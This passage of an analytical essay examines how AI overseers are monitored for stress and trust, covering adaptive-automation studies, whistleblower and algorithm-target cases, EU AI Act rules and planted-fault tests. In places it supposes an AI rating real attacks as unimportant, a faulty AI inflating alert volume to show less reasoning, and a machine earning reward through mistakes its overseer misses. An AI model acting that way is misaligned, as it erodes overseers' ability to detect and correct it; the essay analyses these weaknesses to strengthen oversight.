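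That rating is the weak point because it draws on the AI's own confidence and uncertainty, and on features of its reasoning such as length. If the AI is confident and wrong, it may rate a real attack as unimportant and handle the alert alone, so the sailor sees no odd output that could make him suspicious. An alert that the AI is unsure about would be more likely to reach him, but in that case the AI has already given some warning.

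Random checks could catch some confident mistakes. The proposal requires the system to send people a sample of cases for review, however busy they are. Suppose the AI handles 200 alerts alone during a busy watch, gets four of them wrong, and sends a random 5% for review. The chance that at least one of the four mistakes is in the sample is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 19%

The other four times out of five, the mistakes would go unnoticed until the later audit. A larger sample would catch more of them but take more of the sailor's time when he has the least to spare. Experts on shore could share the work when the boat can communicate, but not when it is deep and silent.

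The paper is also unclear about whether the number of alerts counts towards the load. Its table of rules excludes alerts unrelated to cybersecurity and includes a warning that an attacker might influence alert volume, but its description of the system lists "the alert volume itself" among the inputs. If cyber alerts count, a faulty AI that produced a large number of them would lower its estimate of how much the sailor could review, and would then show him less of its reasoning. This loop could occur even if the sailor did not doubt the AI.

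All of this is still an untested design.

### Asking before taking over

The US Army has tested whether it matters who decides to hand over a task. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 Army aviators on a version of the four-job Multi-Attribute Task Battery. Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions. Handoffs were voluntary in two sessions, where the system suggested turning automation on or off and the aviator decided. They were forced in the other two, where the system moved jobs between the aviator and the automation, and the aviator could not refuse or take a job back.

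The system used a model to estimate workload from the combination of tasks in progress and decide when to act, because the researchers considered using body sensors for this technically infeasible for now. An aviator's doubts therefore could not trigger a handoff. The study tested how to hand over work, but it did not test the full process from sensor reading to handoff.

Voluntary handoffs helped the aviators understand what was going on. The researchers froze the simulation at random moments and asked questions about it. On questions about the broader situation, scores averaged about 0.84 out of 1 with voluntary handoffs and 0.64 with forced ones. Part of this gap may exist because one question asked which tasks had been automated, and people are likely to remember a change they made themselves.

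The results on trust are harder to interpret. Vogl and colleagues measured trust partly by how long aviators looked at a job while it was automated, counting more looking as less trust. The clearest difference was in the fuel management job, where the average share of looking time was about 26% with forced handoffs and 13% with voluntary ones. They describe the extra looking as "over-monitoring" and conclude that voluntary handoffs improved trust, but the aviators' own ratings of trust did not differ significantly.

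Calling monitoring excessive requires knowing how much would have been enough. The researchers had set the automation to score about 80% on the fuel job, roughly as well as a novice or slightly better, so the aviators had reason to watch it. They also had to be ready to take the fuel tanks back at any moment. They answered questions about the current state of the system better with forced handoffs, scoring about 0.64 compared with 0.56, possibly because the extra monitoring kept them informed.

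Vogl and colleagues are partly right, though, because an aviator who saw the automation make a mistake during a forced handoff could do nothing about it, so some of that attention was wasted. The remedy is to let aviators step in, as voluntary handoffs do. Monitoring then falls as a side effect. Less monitoring isn't a good target in itself, because an aviator who had stopped caring about the fuel would also check it less.

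The study nevertheless suggests that future systems could use live measurements of looking time to detect falling trust, then change the timing of handoffs or the information on display to restore confidence. This would create another loop, in which an overseer who looked longer at a machine because it was making mistakes would trigger changes meant to reassure her. Systems that respond to wandering attention, such as Air-Guardian, face a similar difficulty because they must distinguish a pilot whose attention has drifted from one who is studying a doubtful reading.

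The study also varied how much information aviators had about the automation. In two sessions, a panel showed them their estimated workload and the thresholds at which the system would act. An earlier review by USAARL, the same laboratory, had recommended more transparency of this kind. The new study recommends hiding such information by default in demanding operations because the panel raised workload and impaired awareness.

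This recommendation would matter to a suspicious overseer, who needs to see why a machine is acting, but the evidence for it is doubtful. The study's averages contradict it on two important measures. Multitasking efficiency averaged about 0.80 with the panel and 0.63 without it. On questions about what would happen next, aviators averaged about 0.63 with the panel and 0.29 without it. The researchers had reversed the multitasking scale so that higher values meant more workload, and they may have misread its direction afterwards. Aviators did understand the broader situation somewhat better without the panel, and they rated their workload about the same either way. The study is better evidence for asking people before taking over their work than for hiding the machine's reasons.

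Voluntary handoffs resemble CODA's Proactive-Light. Proactive-Strong falls between the experiment's two conditions because the controller can still refuse but has to do so quickly.

### When relief leaves more room for doubt

Defenders of adaptive automation can reply that relief from routine work gives overseers more time to question the automation. If the assistant changes transponder codes and passes on routine information, the controller can use the time saved to compare the forecast with the radar. This fits the earlier evidence that busy people question automation less. The controllers in Madrid were also more vigilant and less tired with CODA's help.

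Whether the reply works depends partly on how much supervision the transferred work needs. A wrong transponder code is usually easy to see and correct, so the assistant should save the controller effort by taking over that task, even if she has become wary. A whole flight needs more supervision, because she has to keep track of where the aircraft is going and what the assistant intends. The controllers who helped design CODA seem to have understood this, as one comment from the workshops was "You don't want to lose time by checking."

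The effect of a transfer also depends on whether the controller doubts the software that takes over. Bonelli describes CODA as activating other AI tools, which the project did not develop. If the controller distrusts the traffic forecast and a separate tool takes over the transponder codes, the transfer relieves her without giving the forecast more influence. But if one assistant does both jobs, or both tools depend on the same forecast, each transfer lets the suspected fault affect more of the work.

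The controller can also choose what to hand over better than the system can, because she knows what worries her. In Proactive-Light, she can accept help with the codes and refuse help with anything that depends on the forecast. Deciding takes effort, and someone close to her limit may need the system to act first. But a controller who is too overloaded to approve a transfer will also struggle to veto one within a few seconds.

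The extra work could go to another person instead of a machine. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1* lists splitting the sector as another response that CODA might request. Splitting normally gives part of the airspace to a second controller, which relieves the first without relying more on the assistant. The second controller could also notice the bad forecast. But splitting takes staff, and Veyrié and colleagues cite staffing constraints as one of the pressures behind automating air traffic control.

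An assistant can also offer guidance or a well-timed reminder instead of automating a whole task (Causse, 2025). In the example, the controller's routine tasks are piling up while she checks forecasts. A reminder that a handover is due would help her and leave every decision to her.

An earlier European project, MINIMA, used brain readings to estimate controllers' state and activated extra tasks for them accordingly. According to MINIMA's *Evaluation Results* (2018), the aim was to keep controllers from losing track of a highly automated system for managing arrivals. Adding tasks suits an overseer whose attention is drifting, but would be a poor response to one who is overloaded. A monitor that could distinguish between the two could show whether to add or remove work, but it would also need information about the forecast to decide which work to leave with the controller.

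## When the reading counts against the person

An overseer who loses two flights to an assistant for an afternoon has lost some influence. If a manager uses the reading to judge her, she could also lose her standing, the other half of premise 4. CODA's designers say its mental-state index is not a fitness-for-duty label, but they can't control how an employer uses it.

The most direct evidence would be a case in which a sensor recorded strain while someone doubted an AI system, and an employer then disciplined, reassigned or discredited that person because of the reading. The cases below are only comparisons. They involve a psychiatrist, military commanders and a performance target, but no stress sensor, so they can't settle whether this has happened to an overseer of AI. Such a case would also be hard for outsiders to find, because personnel files are private and the employer might record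 only that the person was tired.

### A pilot sent for psychiatric evaluation

Karlene Petitt was a first officer at Delta Air Lines. In January 2016 she gave two senior flight executives a 43-page report on the airline's safety culture, which raised concerns about pilot fatigue, training, training records and safety management. In March a human resources manager interviewed her for about three hours. Nine days later one of the executives, Jim Graham, referred her for a mental health evaluation under a procedure in the pilots' contract, and Delta grounded her.

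A psychiatrist working for Delta diagnosed the pilot with bipolar disorder. A panel at the Mayo Clinic found no psychiatric disorder, and a third doctor, whom both sides had agreed on, found her fit to fly. She kept her medical certificate.

Petitt complained under a US law that protects aviation whistleblowers. In the U.S. Department of Labor's *Decision and Order Granting Relief* (2020), Judge Scott Morris found that Delta had retaliated against her. Delta said it had acted because of the March interview, but Graham had already suggested an evaluation in an email the previous November. Graham himself said such evaluations normally follow problems in flying or training, but no witness questioned how well Petitt flew. Morris wrote that it was improper to "weaponize" the procedure to obtain "blind compliance" from pilots.

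Delta had emphasized the paranoid thoughts that Petitt allegedly expressed in the interview. Morris answered that even if she had been somewhat paranoid, this "was not unreasonable" for a pilot who had blown the whistle on a large airline. That is close to the philosophers' idea of a fitting emotion. The interviewer's notes could describe how Petitt came across but could not show whether she had good reason to feel that way.

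In March 2022 an appeal board upheld the finding of retaliation. According to a U.S. Department of Labor summary, the board disagreed with Morris on one general point, holding that a mental health referral does not always count as an action against the employee. Whether it does depends on factors such as how long the process lasts, whether it is routine, and whether the employer acts in good faith and treats similar employees alike. The board also cancelled a $500,000 award for distress and lost reputation because Petitt had not given enough evidence of the harm.

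That June, Morris gave Delta 30 days to publish the 2020 ruling to its pilots (U.S. Department of Labor, *Order Granting Complainant’s Motion to Direct Respondent to Publish and Post*, 2022). The two sides settled in October. The terms are not public, but Flying's *Delta Air Lines Settles With Pilot Who Raised Safety Concerns* puts the sum at about $500,000.

Petitt's doubts were about an airline, not a machine, and Morris found that Delta had manipulated the process, whereas a supervisor who misreads a strain score may mean no harm. The case is therefore good evidence that an organisation can treat justified concern as a symptom, but little evidence of how often an honest organisation would do so.

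One part of it does apply to sensors. Delta argued that Graham could hardly have ignored the recommendation of its top medical professional. Morris was unimpressed, and remarked that deferring to others is the best way for a decision-maker to insulate himself. A strain score could give a manager the same kind of protection, and more convincingly, because a wristband's reading isn't influenced by a grudge.

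Sensor records might also have helped Petitt. Morris noted the lack of objective evidence for starting the evaluation, and a year of normal readings would have made it even harder to call her unfit. But such records would help only someone whose readings stayed normal, and a person in a long dispute with her employer may well be under strain.

### Protected speech and unprotected checking

The US military forbids anyone to refer a service member for a mental health evaluation as a reprisal for a lawful, protected communication. The rule is in *Mental Health Evaluations of Service Members* (2026), issued by the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) and in effect since 27 July 2026. Anyone who suspects a reprisal can complain to an inspector general.

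The rule matters because a commander-directed evaluation has the same status as any other military order. Commanders can direct one if, for example, they think a mental disorder may be affecting someone's fitness for duty or causing "significant changes in performance". An operator's performance has changed significantly if he suddenly takes three times as long to answer an AI system's recommendations. A commander who saw this in a log and sincerely suspected a breakdown would not be taking reprisals, even if the operator had found a fault in the system.

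Protection under these rules also depends on communicating a concern. In Petitt's case, the appeal board held that an email from November 2015 was protected because it raised safety concerns and asked for a meeting to discuss them. The air traffic controller in the original example is still measuring the distance between two aircraft and may have nothing to report yet. Her wristband and the software's log can mark her as strained before she has told anyone what worries her, when whistleblower rules probably protect her least.

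These rules were written with a vindictive manager in mind. Suppose instead that an organisation relieves every controller whose strain score stays above 80 for ten minutes. The policy is routine, quick and the same for everyone, so it would look innocent on the appeal board's factors. But if controllers who have found a fault meet that threshold more often than their colleagues, the policy will still relieve them more often.

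### Discipline for departing from an algorithm

A closer comparison comes from American health insurance. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need to stay in a nursing home for rehabilitation, and had case managers follow the patients' progress.

According to an Ars Technica article in the AI Incident Database, which draws on internal documents that the news site STAT obtained, NaviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep stays within 3% of the length the algorithm projected. In 2023 it narrowed the target to 1%. Case managers who missed the target faced discipline or firing.

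Suppose a case manager has 50 patients and the algorithm projects 20 days for each, or 1,000 days in all. If the target applies to the total, that total may differ from the projection by only 10 days. One patient who needs two more weeks would put her over the limit, unless others went home early.

The Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT’s ‘Denied by AI’ series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024) recounts that when some employees argued that patients needed longer, the company's medical reviewers deferred to the algorithm. One case manager told STAT that the company had fired her for missing the target and falling behind on paperwork. With two reasons given, nobody outside the company can tell how much the missed target counted.

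NaviHealth disputes the broader account. A spokesperson told KFF Health News that the company did not use the algorithm to make coverage decisions and that its projections "are estimates only". Patients' families have sued, and the *Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al. Complaint* (2023) alleges that employees who deviate are "disciplined and terminated" whether or not a patient needs more care. This allegation is not fully independent support, because the complaint cites STAT's reporting. The internal documents are stronger evidence, at least for the targets.

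The target measured these employees' disagreement with the algorithm and treated it as poor performance, as premise 3 describes, without any estimate of when the algorithm was wrong. The case differs from stress monitoring of AI overseers because no sensor recorded the employees' stress and their job was not to look for faults in the algorithm. A trust score that a manager used in the same way would have the same defect and would be harder to contest. An employee who missed the target could at least point to a patient who still couldn't walk.

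### Hiding the strain

A penalty can change behaviour even if no one receives it, because controllers who fear a high reading may try to avoid one. They can't do much about their pulse, but they can stop opening the raw data, accept proposals a little faster, or keep a doubt to themselves until they are sure.

Some evidence suggests that people would react this way. For *Emotion AI at Work*, Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi (2023) interviewed 15 US workers about software that infers emotions. The workers saw it as a deep invasion of privacy, and the researchers concluded that people may manage the emotions they show to keep their real ones private. In a related survey by Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues (2023), some people feared that employers would accept wrong inferences without question. These studies are mostly about what people expect, which may differ from what they would do after a year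 of wearing a sensor.

Pilots have faced a similar choice for decades, because a diagnosis can cost them the medical certificate they need to fly. In *Healthcare Avoidance in Aircraft Pilots Due to Concern for Aeromedical Certificate Loss*, Hoffman and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,765 US pilots, and more than half reported having avoided healthcare for fear of losing their certificate. Pilots with something to say about the issue may have been more likely to respond, and the survey covered all kinds of healthcare. The results still suggest that people whose jobs depend on appearing healthy will often hide a problem, even from those who could help.

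Hiding strain and hiding doubt are different things, but an overseer may have to do both at once, since the same extra checks reveal both. The earlier example of 10,000 outputs, in which a missed fault did as much damage as 100 needless checks, can show what this might cost. Suppose that each check also raises the overseer's strain score, and that she minds this as much as doing nine more needless checks. She will then check only when

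chance of a fault × 100 = chance that the output is sound × 1 + 9

or better, which means a chance of about 10%.

| | No cost to her | Each check hurts her score |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault at which she checks | 1% | 10% |
| Faults caught (of 100) | 89 | 61 |
| Needless checks | about 1,065 | about 135 |
| Doubts that prove right | 8% | 31% |
| Total damage and checking | about 2,130 | about 4,000 |

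She can tell faulty outputs from sound ones as well as before, but she lets 28 more faults through, and the total cost nearly doubles. Yet every figure her manager is likely to see has improved. She is calmer and faster, and the share of her doubts that prove right has nearly quadrupled. The size of the personal cost is made up, and the example generously assumes that she cares about a missed fault as much as the organisation does.

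Monitoring may also cause some of the strain it measures. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* warn that continuous monitoring with wearables may increase stress at work.

Whether people hide high readings depends on what they believe will happen to the data. A controller who has seen high readings lead to an extra colleague and a longer break has little reason to hide hers, but one who has seen a friend lose a shift over them will be harder to convince that hers are safe to share, whatever the written policy is.

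### What European law allows in late 2026

The European Union goes further than the American rules by restricting the measurement itself. Article 5 of the AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has been in place since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. The Commission published non-binding guidelines two days later, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over how the ban is interpreted.

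The ban covers inferences from *biometric data*, which the Commission interprets broadly to include heartbeats, eye tracking, brain recordings and typing patterns. Whether the ban applies also depends largely on what the employer is trying to infer.

| What the system does | How the Commission treats it |
|---|---|
| Detects a pilot's or driver's fatigue to prevent accidents | outside the ban, because fatigue is a physical state |
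| Measures employees' anxiety or general stress levels | banned |
| Measures stress where it would pose a specific danger, as with dangerous machines | allowed if strictly necessary |
| Records where someone looks | outside the ban, unless the system also infers arousal or anxiety |
| Infers mood from written text | outside the ban, because text is not biometric data |

An employer who relies on the safety exception may not use the data for anything else, such as assessing performance. The employer must also limit the monitoring in time and scale, and should first consider whether something less intrusive would do. Because safety here means life and health, an air traffic control service could probably justify measuring stress in some situations, but a bank could not do so to help the people who oversee its fraud-detection software.

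This protects a controller in Europe against the third kind of penalty, a mark against the person. An employer who measures her stress for safety and then cites it in her appraisal is acting against the Commission's guidelines.

The protection has a gap where the readings are ambiguous. If the system labels a controller's state "stress", the ban applies and her employer needs the exception. If it labels the same pulse and slow answers "fatigue", neither the ban nor its limit on other uses applies, although data protection law still does. A controller would therefore lose protection if a monitor mistook her doubt for tiredness. The guidelines do not make clear whether the ban covers workload, and it is also uncertain whether it covers trust scores. The Commission says employers may not get round the ban by calling an emotion an attitude, so the ban might cover distrust that a system infers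 from gaze, but it probably would not cover a plain count of rejected proposals.

None of this applies to the armed forces, where much of the research on operator monitoring takes place. Article 2 of the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

The Act also addresses the opposite failing, over-reliance on AI. Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that overseers can detect anomalies and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on outputs, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming this tendency, known as automation bias. Article 14 does not name excessive distrust, and it requires that overseers be able to disregard or override an output, which suggests that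 lawmakers were not mainly worried about distrustful overseers.

But Article 14 is of limited use to an overseer whose employer marks them down for overriding a system, because it covers how providers build the system and does not forbid the employer to do this. It also doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply in August 2026. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* announcement, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products.

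Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, regulators must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account" when they write certain civil aviation rules for AI safety components. How Article 14 of the Act affects an air traffic controller would therefore depend on how those regulators translate it into aviation rules.

### The employer's case

In March 2015 a Germanwings first officer deliberately flew an airliner into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Delta referred to this crash repeatedly in the Petitt case, asking in effect what people would say if an airline ignored a warning about a pilot's mental health and something similar happened.

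It is a fair question, and Morris did not dismiss it. He distinguished Petitt's case from Germanwings mainly because of the evidence that her safety report had led to her referral. But he said that the evaluation procedure, when properly used, was "a valuable and needed tool", above all for the public. He thought Delta's version did too little to protect the public, since a pilot grounded by Delta could still fly for another employer. Delta told the FAA about the bipolar diagnosis only after other doctors had put it in doubt, though an employer who sincerely believed a pilot was dangerous would have had reason to report it sooner.

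The military rules also require commanders to make every attempt to arrange an emergency evaluation if someone seems likely to cause serious injury because of a mental disorder. Commanders may not substitute a gentler measure when they have a significant concern about safety. An employer who can see that an overseer is impaired but leaves her at her post fails both her and the people she protects.

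The employer doesn't have to be sure that the controller is impaired, either. In the earlier example of a high arousal reading, the final estimates were a 33% chance that she was impaired and a 47% chance that she had found a real fault. Suppose that leaving an impaired controller at work is ten times as bad as relieving a fit one. Relieving her is then the better choice whenever the chance of impairment is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. At 33%, the supervisor should relieve her, even though she is more likely to have found a real fault than to be impaired.

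This is a strong argument for relieving people early, but it does not support a mark on her record. If wrongly recording her as unfit is as bad as failing to record someone who is unfit, the employer needs the chance of impairment to be above 50%, and here it is 33%. The two decisions need different amounts of evidence, so an organisation that makes them together will either relieve people too late or record them as unfit on too little evidence.

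Relieving an overseer also does more harm than the example assumes if she is the only person who noticed the fault and she goes home without telling anyone. The calculation works only if she can pass on her doubt, and the evidence for it, to whoever takes her place.

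## Using the overseer's alarm as evidence about the machine

A competent overseer spends her shift watching the machine, and her alarm is often a response to something it has done, so her strain reading could be a reason to inspect it. Monitoring systems usually treat such a reading as information about the person wearing the sensor. But if a controller goes home without explaining her doubt about the assistant, the reading may still contain a little of what she knew about it.

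An overseer's alarm is useful evidence about the machine only if people's reactions correspond closely enough to its faults. Researchers have tested whether they do in people watching algorithms and robots, and hospitals have tried something similar with nurses.

### Brain responses to a machine's mistakes

In *Learning From the Slips of Others* (2018), de Visser, Beatty and colleagues recorded EEG from 21 people as they watched four algorithms do a simple task. Nineteen of them gave usable data. An arrow pointed left or right, and a light showed which direction the algorithm had chosen. Two of the algorithms were correct 90% of the time and the other two 60% of the time. The researchers told participants that top programmers had written one algorithm at each accuracy level and poor programmers had written the other.

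When people see someone else make a mistake, their EEG typically dips and then rises. The dip, called the observational error-related negativity, probably reflects automatic detection of the error, and the rise, called the observational error positivity, probably reflects awareness of it. Both appeared within about a third of a second of the algorithms' mistakes, but only the rise differed between reliable and unreliable algorithms.

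The response was larger when the more reliable algorithms made mistakes, the opposite of what someone hoping to use it as an alarm would expect. Mistakes by the 90% reliable algorithms produced an average response of 6.3 microvolts, compared with 3.6 for the 60% reliable ones. The response was also larger when people reported more trust in the algorithm. De Visser and colleagues attribute this to surprise, since a mistake stands out more when mistakes are rare.

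A monitor that took the largest responses as a sign of the worst machine would therefore get the ranking backwards. Averaging over all the choices, right and wrong, gives a better result. Correct choices produced 0.2 microvolts for the 90% algorithms and 1.2 for the 60% ones, so the averages are

90% algorithms: 0.1 × 6.3 + 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 0.8

60% algorithms: 0.4 × 3.6 + 0.6 × 1.2 ≈ 2.2

The unreliable algorithms now score nearly three times as high. But these figures come from dozens or hundreds of choices per person, and a single response is much noisier. The task was also so easy that anyone could see at a glance whether the algorithm was right, and a wrong forecast that looked right would not produce this response.

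### Letting a robot act on the signal

Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues (2017), in *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, connected this kind of signal to a robot's controls. A light showed the person which of two objects was correct, and the robot began to reach for one. Software then examined 0.8 seconds of the person's EEG. If it detected a response to an error, the robot switched to the other object. Twelve people took part, but only five controlled the robot live, and the researchers left out one of those five because he had been meditating.

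Even when the researchers reanalysed the live sessions with all the data, the software was right only 64% of the time, compared with 56% by chance. The robot's own first choice was right about 70% of the time. A robot that always followed the signal would therefore have done slightly worse than one that ignored it.

When the robot misunderstood the person and switched from the correct object to the wrong one, the brain's response was about twice as large, and the software was right about 87% of the time, compared with 58% by chance. An overseer's signal may likewise be clearest when she has tried to correct a machine and it has done the opposite.

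Weak signals become more useful in large numbers. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used EEG recordings from 12 people who had watched a real robot make mistakes. They played the recordings back to train a simulated robot arm to move a can past some obstacles, with a reward of

reward = 1 − probability that the person perceived an error

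Late in training, the arm succeeded 39% of the time, compared with 0% when the only feedback was about collisions and finishing the task, and 54% with a detailed reward that engineers designed by hand. A follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025), found that brain signals also sped up learning on a task the robot could eventually master without them. But nobody watched the simulated arm in Kim and colleagues' experiment, so although it shows that noisy signals can add up, it doesn't show that an overseer would produce them reliably at work.

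This reward would also be a poor choice for a machine that needs oversight. The machine could earn it by making fewer mistakes, or by making mistakes that its overseer doesn't notice. Giving the signal to people who can inspect the machine is safer than training the machine on it.

### What nurses' worry predicts

Hospitals have more practical experience with treating alarm as evidence. Many let a nurse call an emergency team because she is worried about a patient, even if vital signs look normal. *Nurses’ worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, a systematic review, found that worry often came before any change in vital signs, though most of the evidence was retrospective. *When Nurses Worry* (Byrne, Massey and colleagues, 2025) adds that it is not always clear what nurses mean by worry.

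Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019), in *The fifth vital sign?*, asked nurses on four hospital units to rate their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 and update the rating when their worry changed. They collected ratings for 31,159 patient-shifts. On an average day, a patient had a 0.15% chance of needing a transfer to intensive care. After a rating of 3 or 4 the chance was 2.6%, and after a 4 it was 5.8%.

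About 94% of even the highest worry ratings were not followed by a transfer to intensive care. But three reviewers who didn't know the nurses' ratings also examined each of the 492 cases in which nurses had suspected that a patient was getting worse. In 77% of cases, at least two of them agreed that the patient had been deteriorating and should have had a doctor's assessment. Most of the worry was therefore warranted, although few of the patients went to intensive care. Some may have avoided it because the nurse called for help. But a worried nurse's call may also have led to some of the transfers, which would make worry look more predictive than it was.

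Emergency calls at a hospital in São Paulo support the view that nurses' worry is well founded. Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues (2025), in *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes*, examined 4,634 calls, 27% of which were prompted by worry alone. Of the patients in those calls, 40% went to intensive care, compared with 50% when abnormal vital signs alone prompted the call. Nurses may have caught these patients earlier, or the patients may have been less ill to begin with.

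### CONCERN: reading the nurse to learn about the patient

An American warning system called CONCERN detects nurses' worry without asking them about it. According to CU Anschutz, a medical campus of the University of Colorado, it relies on concerned nurses changing how they measure a patient. They may check more often or at different times, and write extra comments. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* notes that colleagues rarely read these comments. Every hour, CONCERN's software looks for these patterns and gives each patient a green, yellow or red mark that the whole care team can see.

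Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly chose 37 of 74 hospital units to receive the marks, and analysed 60,893 hospital stays. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025. In the units with CONCERN, 0.55% of patients died, compared with 0.95% in the others. After adjusting for age, other illnesses and similar factors, the researchers found a 35.6% lower risk of death. Sepsis was 7.5% less likely. Stays were about 9% shorter, based on the 2024 paper's averages of 158 and 173 hours, though the paper itself gives 11.2%. Unexpected transfers to intensive care rose by about 25%, perhaps because teams acted sooner. Cardiac arrests did not differ significantly.

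These results are impressive for a system that measures what nurses do, but the trial has limits. It took place in two health systems in the north-eastern United States during the Covid pandemic. The researchers had planned to compare units but compared patients instead, because patients moved between units. They also counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event, so the death figures exclude patients who died after an unexpected transfer to intensive care. If the CONCERN units had matched the other units' rates, they would have had about 58 fewer of these transfers and 133 more deaths. Even if all the extra transferred patients had died, their deaths would explain less than half of the difference.

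For AI oversight, CONCERN's method matters more than the size of the effect. CONCERN treats extra checking as evidence about whatever the person is checking, whereas some trust scores built from similar logs treat it as evidence of low trust.

Like experienced overseers, nurses see similar cases every day and get quick feedback. Romero-Brufau and colleagues think this helps nurses recognise trouble.

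But an AI assistant, unlike a patient, may recommend what its overseer should do and control what she sees, so a fault in it can hide the evidence that would have alarmed her. When a nurse measures one patient more often, it is also fairly clear whom she is worried about, whereas a controller's racing pulse could be a reaction to the assistant, the two aircraft or her sick child. Finally, Rossetti and colleagues built their model from 217,166 hospital stays with known outcomes, and few organisations are likely to have a comparable record of their AI system's faults.

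Worry can also have causes unrelated to the patient or the machine. Gentil and colleagues acknowledge that workload may affect how much risk nurses perceive, but they did not study this effect. Operators in a short-staffed control room may be tense even when their assistant works perfectly, and a rumour about a bad update can alarm a whole shift. Short staffing could also hide worry, since a nurse with too many patients has less time for the extra checks that CONCERN detects.

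### Rules for handling a high reading

These findings suggest some rules for an organisation that monitors its overseers, each of which it could test.

Every strain reading should come with a record of what the machine was doing, including the software version, the outputs on the screen and the data behind them, along with the traffic and staffing at the time. An analyst can then look for readings that several people share, because a fault in an assistant affects everyone who uses it, while fatigue mostly affects people one at a time.

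The made-up figures from the earlier high-arousal example show how much this helps. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the assistant has a fault, and that every controller would notice it. A controller who has noticed a fault has an 80% chance of giving a high reading. Without a fault, the chance is 8.75%, which allows for the few who are impaired. If the controllers' readings are otherwise independent, the chance of a fault rises quickly as more of them give high readings.

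| Controllers with a high reading, out of those using the assistant | Chance that the assistant has a fault |
|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | about 8% |
| 2 of 2 | about 46% |
| 3 of 3 | about 89% |

If only half of the controllers would notice the fault, three high readings out of three bring the chance of a fault to about 57%. A bigger weakness is the assumption that the readings are independent. Suppose that on 5% of shifts a storm or a rumour gives each controller a 50% chance of a high reading. After three high readings, a storm or rumour is more likely than a fault, at 52% compared with 43%. The record therefore needs to cover traffic and staffing too.

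To test the rule, the organisation can compare the assistant's fault rate around high readings with its rate at other times when traffic was equally heavy. If the rates are the same, the readings are not evidence about the assistant, and there is no reason to use them this way.

At the costs assumed in the earlier examples, a single high reading justifies checking the assistant as well as the controller, but not switching the assistant off. Someone other than the strained controller should check the assistant, using data that doesn't come from it.

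Someone also has to act on the result. The review *Predicting Patient Deterioration* describes a trial by Bailey and colleagues (2013) with 19,116 patients, in which accurate alerts to a nurse manager did not change transfers or deaths. To test this rule, an organisation could check the assistant after a random half of high readings and compare how soon it finds the assistant's faults in each half.

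Organisations should score an overseer's doubts against planted faults rather than by how often she agrees with the machine. A planted fault is a wrong output that the organisation inserts on purpose and cancels before it can do harm. Because the organisation knows where these faults are, it can count the ones she misses as well as the ones she catches. Every fault she caught would count against her under a target for agreement with the machine, like the one NaviHealth set its case managers.

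Planted faults have drawbacks. If they are as common as real ones, half of the faults that overseers find will be fake, and someone may mistake a real fault for a test and respond too slowly. Planted faults also can't show whether an overseer's doubt about a sound output was reasonable. To assess that, an organisation could follow Romero-Brufau and colleagues and ask reviewers who don't know the overseer's score to judge the evidence she had at the time. It could test this rule by checking whether people who catch more planted faults also catch more of the real ones that later audits uncover.

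**The organisation could keep readings out of personnel files.** To find out whether this makes overseers readier to check the machine, it could introduce the rule in some control rooms first and compare how many planted faults people catch with and without it. If the number is the same, fear of what goes in their files was probably not holding them back. Someone who is exhausted every week still needs help, so an occupational health service could hold the readings instead of managers.

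### An experiment with planted faults

None of this settles premise 2, that instruments cannot reliably tell warranted suspicion from impairment or groundless distrust. Researchers could test it by giving trained overseers a faulty assistant in some sessions and a sound one in others. In half of each kind of session, they would add stress unrelated to the assistant, for example by telling the overseers that they will have to give a speech afterwards. Each overseer would complete all four combinations in random order.

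The researchers would train the monitor on other people beforehand and then leave it unchanged. Participants who doubted an output would press a key and briefly give a reason, but the monitor would receive neither the keypress nor the reason. Participants would count as having found the planted fault only if their reason matched it.

The main result would be how often the monitor flags people who have correctly found a fault. The monitor flags someone when their reading is high enough to move work to the assistant or alert a supervisor. The table gives invented results for three possible monitors.

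| Session | Monitor A | Monitor B | Monitor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault, no added stress | 5% flagged | 5% flagged | 5% flagged |
| No fault, added stress | 60% | 60% | 8% |
| Fault found, no added stress | 50% | 7% | 6% |
| Fault found, added stress | 75% | 62% | 9% |

Monitor A would support premise 2 because it flags people who have found a fault almost as often as people under unrelated stress. Monitor B would count against the premise because it flags only a minority of people who have found a fault. Monitor C also flags only a minority of them, but only because it hardly detects stress, so its results don't show whether a working monitor could distinguish the two groups.

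Stress is not the same as impairment, so a full test would need further sessions with sleep-deprived people. It would also need sessions in which the researchers spread a false rumour that the assistant is unreliable. If a monitor gave the same readings for people who believed the rumour and people who had found a real fault, that would support the other half of premise 2. A body sensor might well fail to distinguish the two groups, since both believe something is wrong. A monitor with data about the assistant would have a better chance.

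The sample would have to be larger than in most of the sensor studies. Researchers would need about 75 people who find the fault to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a 20% flag rate among them from a normal rate of 5%. If 60% of participants find the fault, they would have to recruit about 125. This calculation treats the two sets of sessions as independent, and comparing people with themselves could reduce the number.

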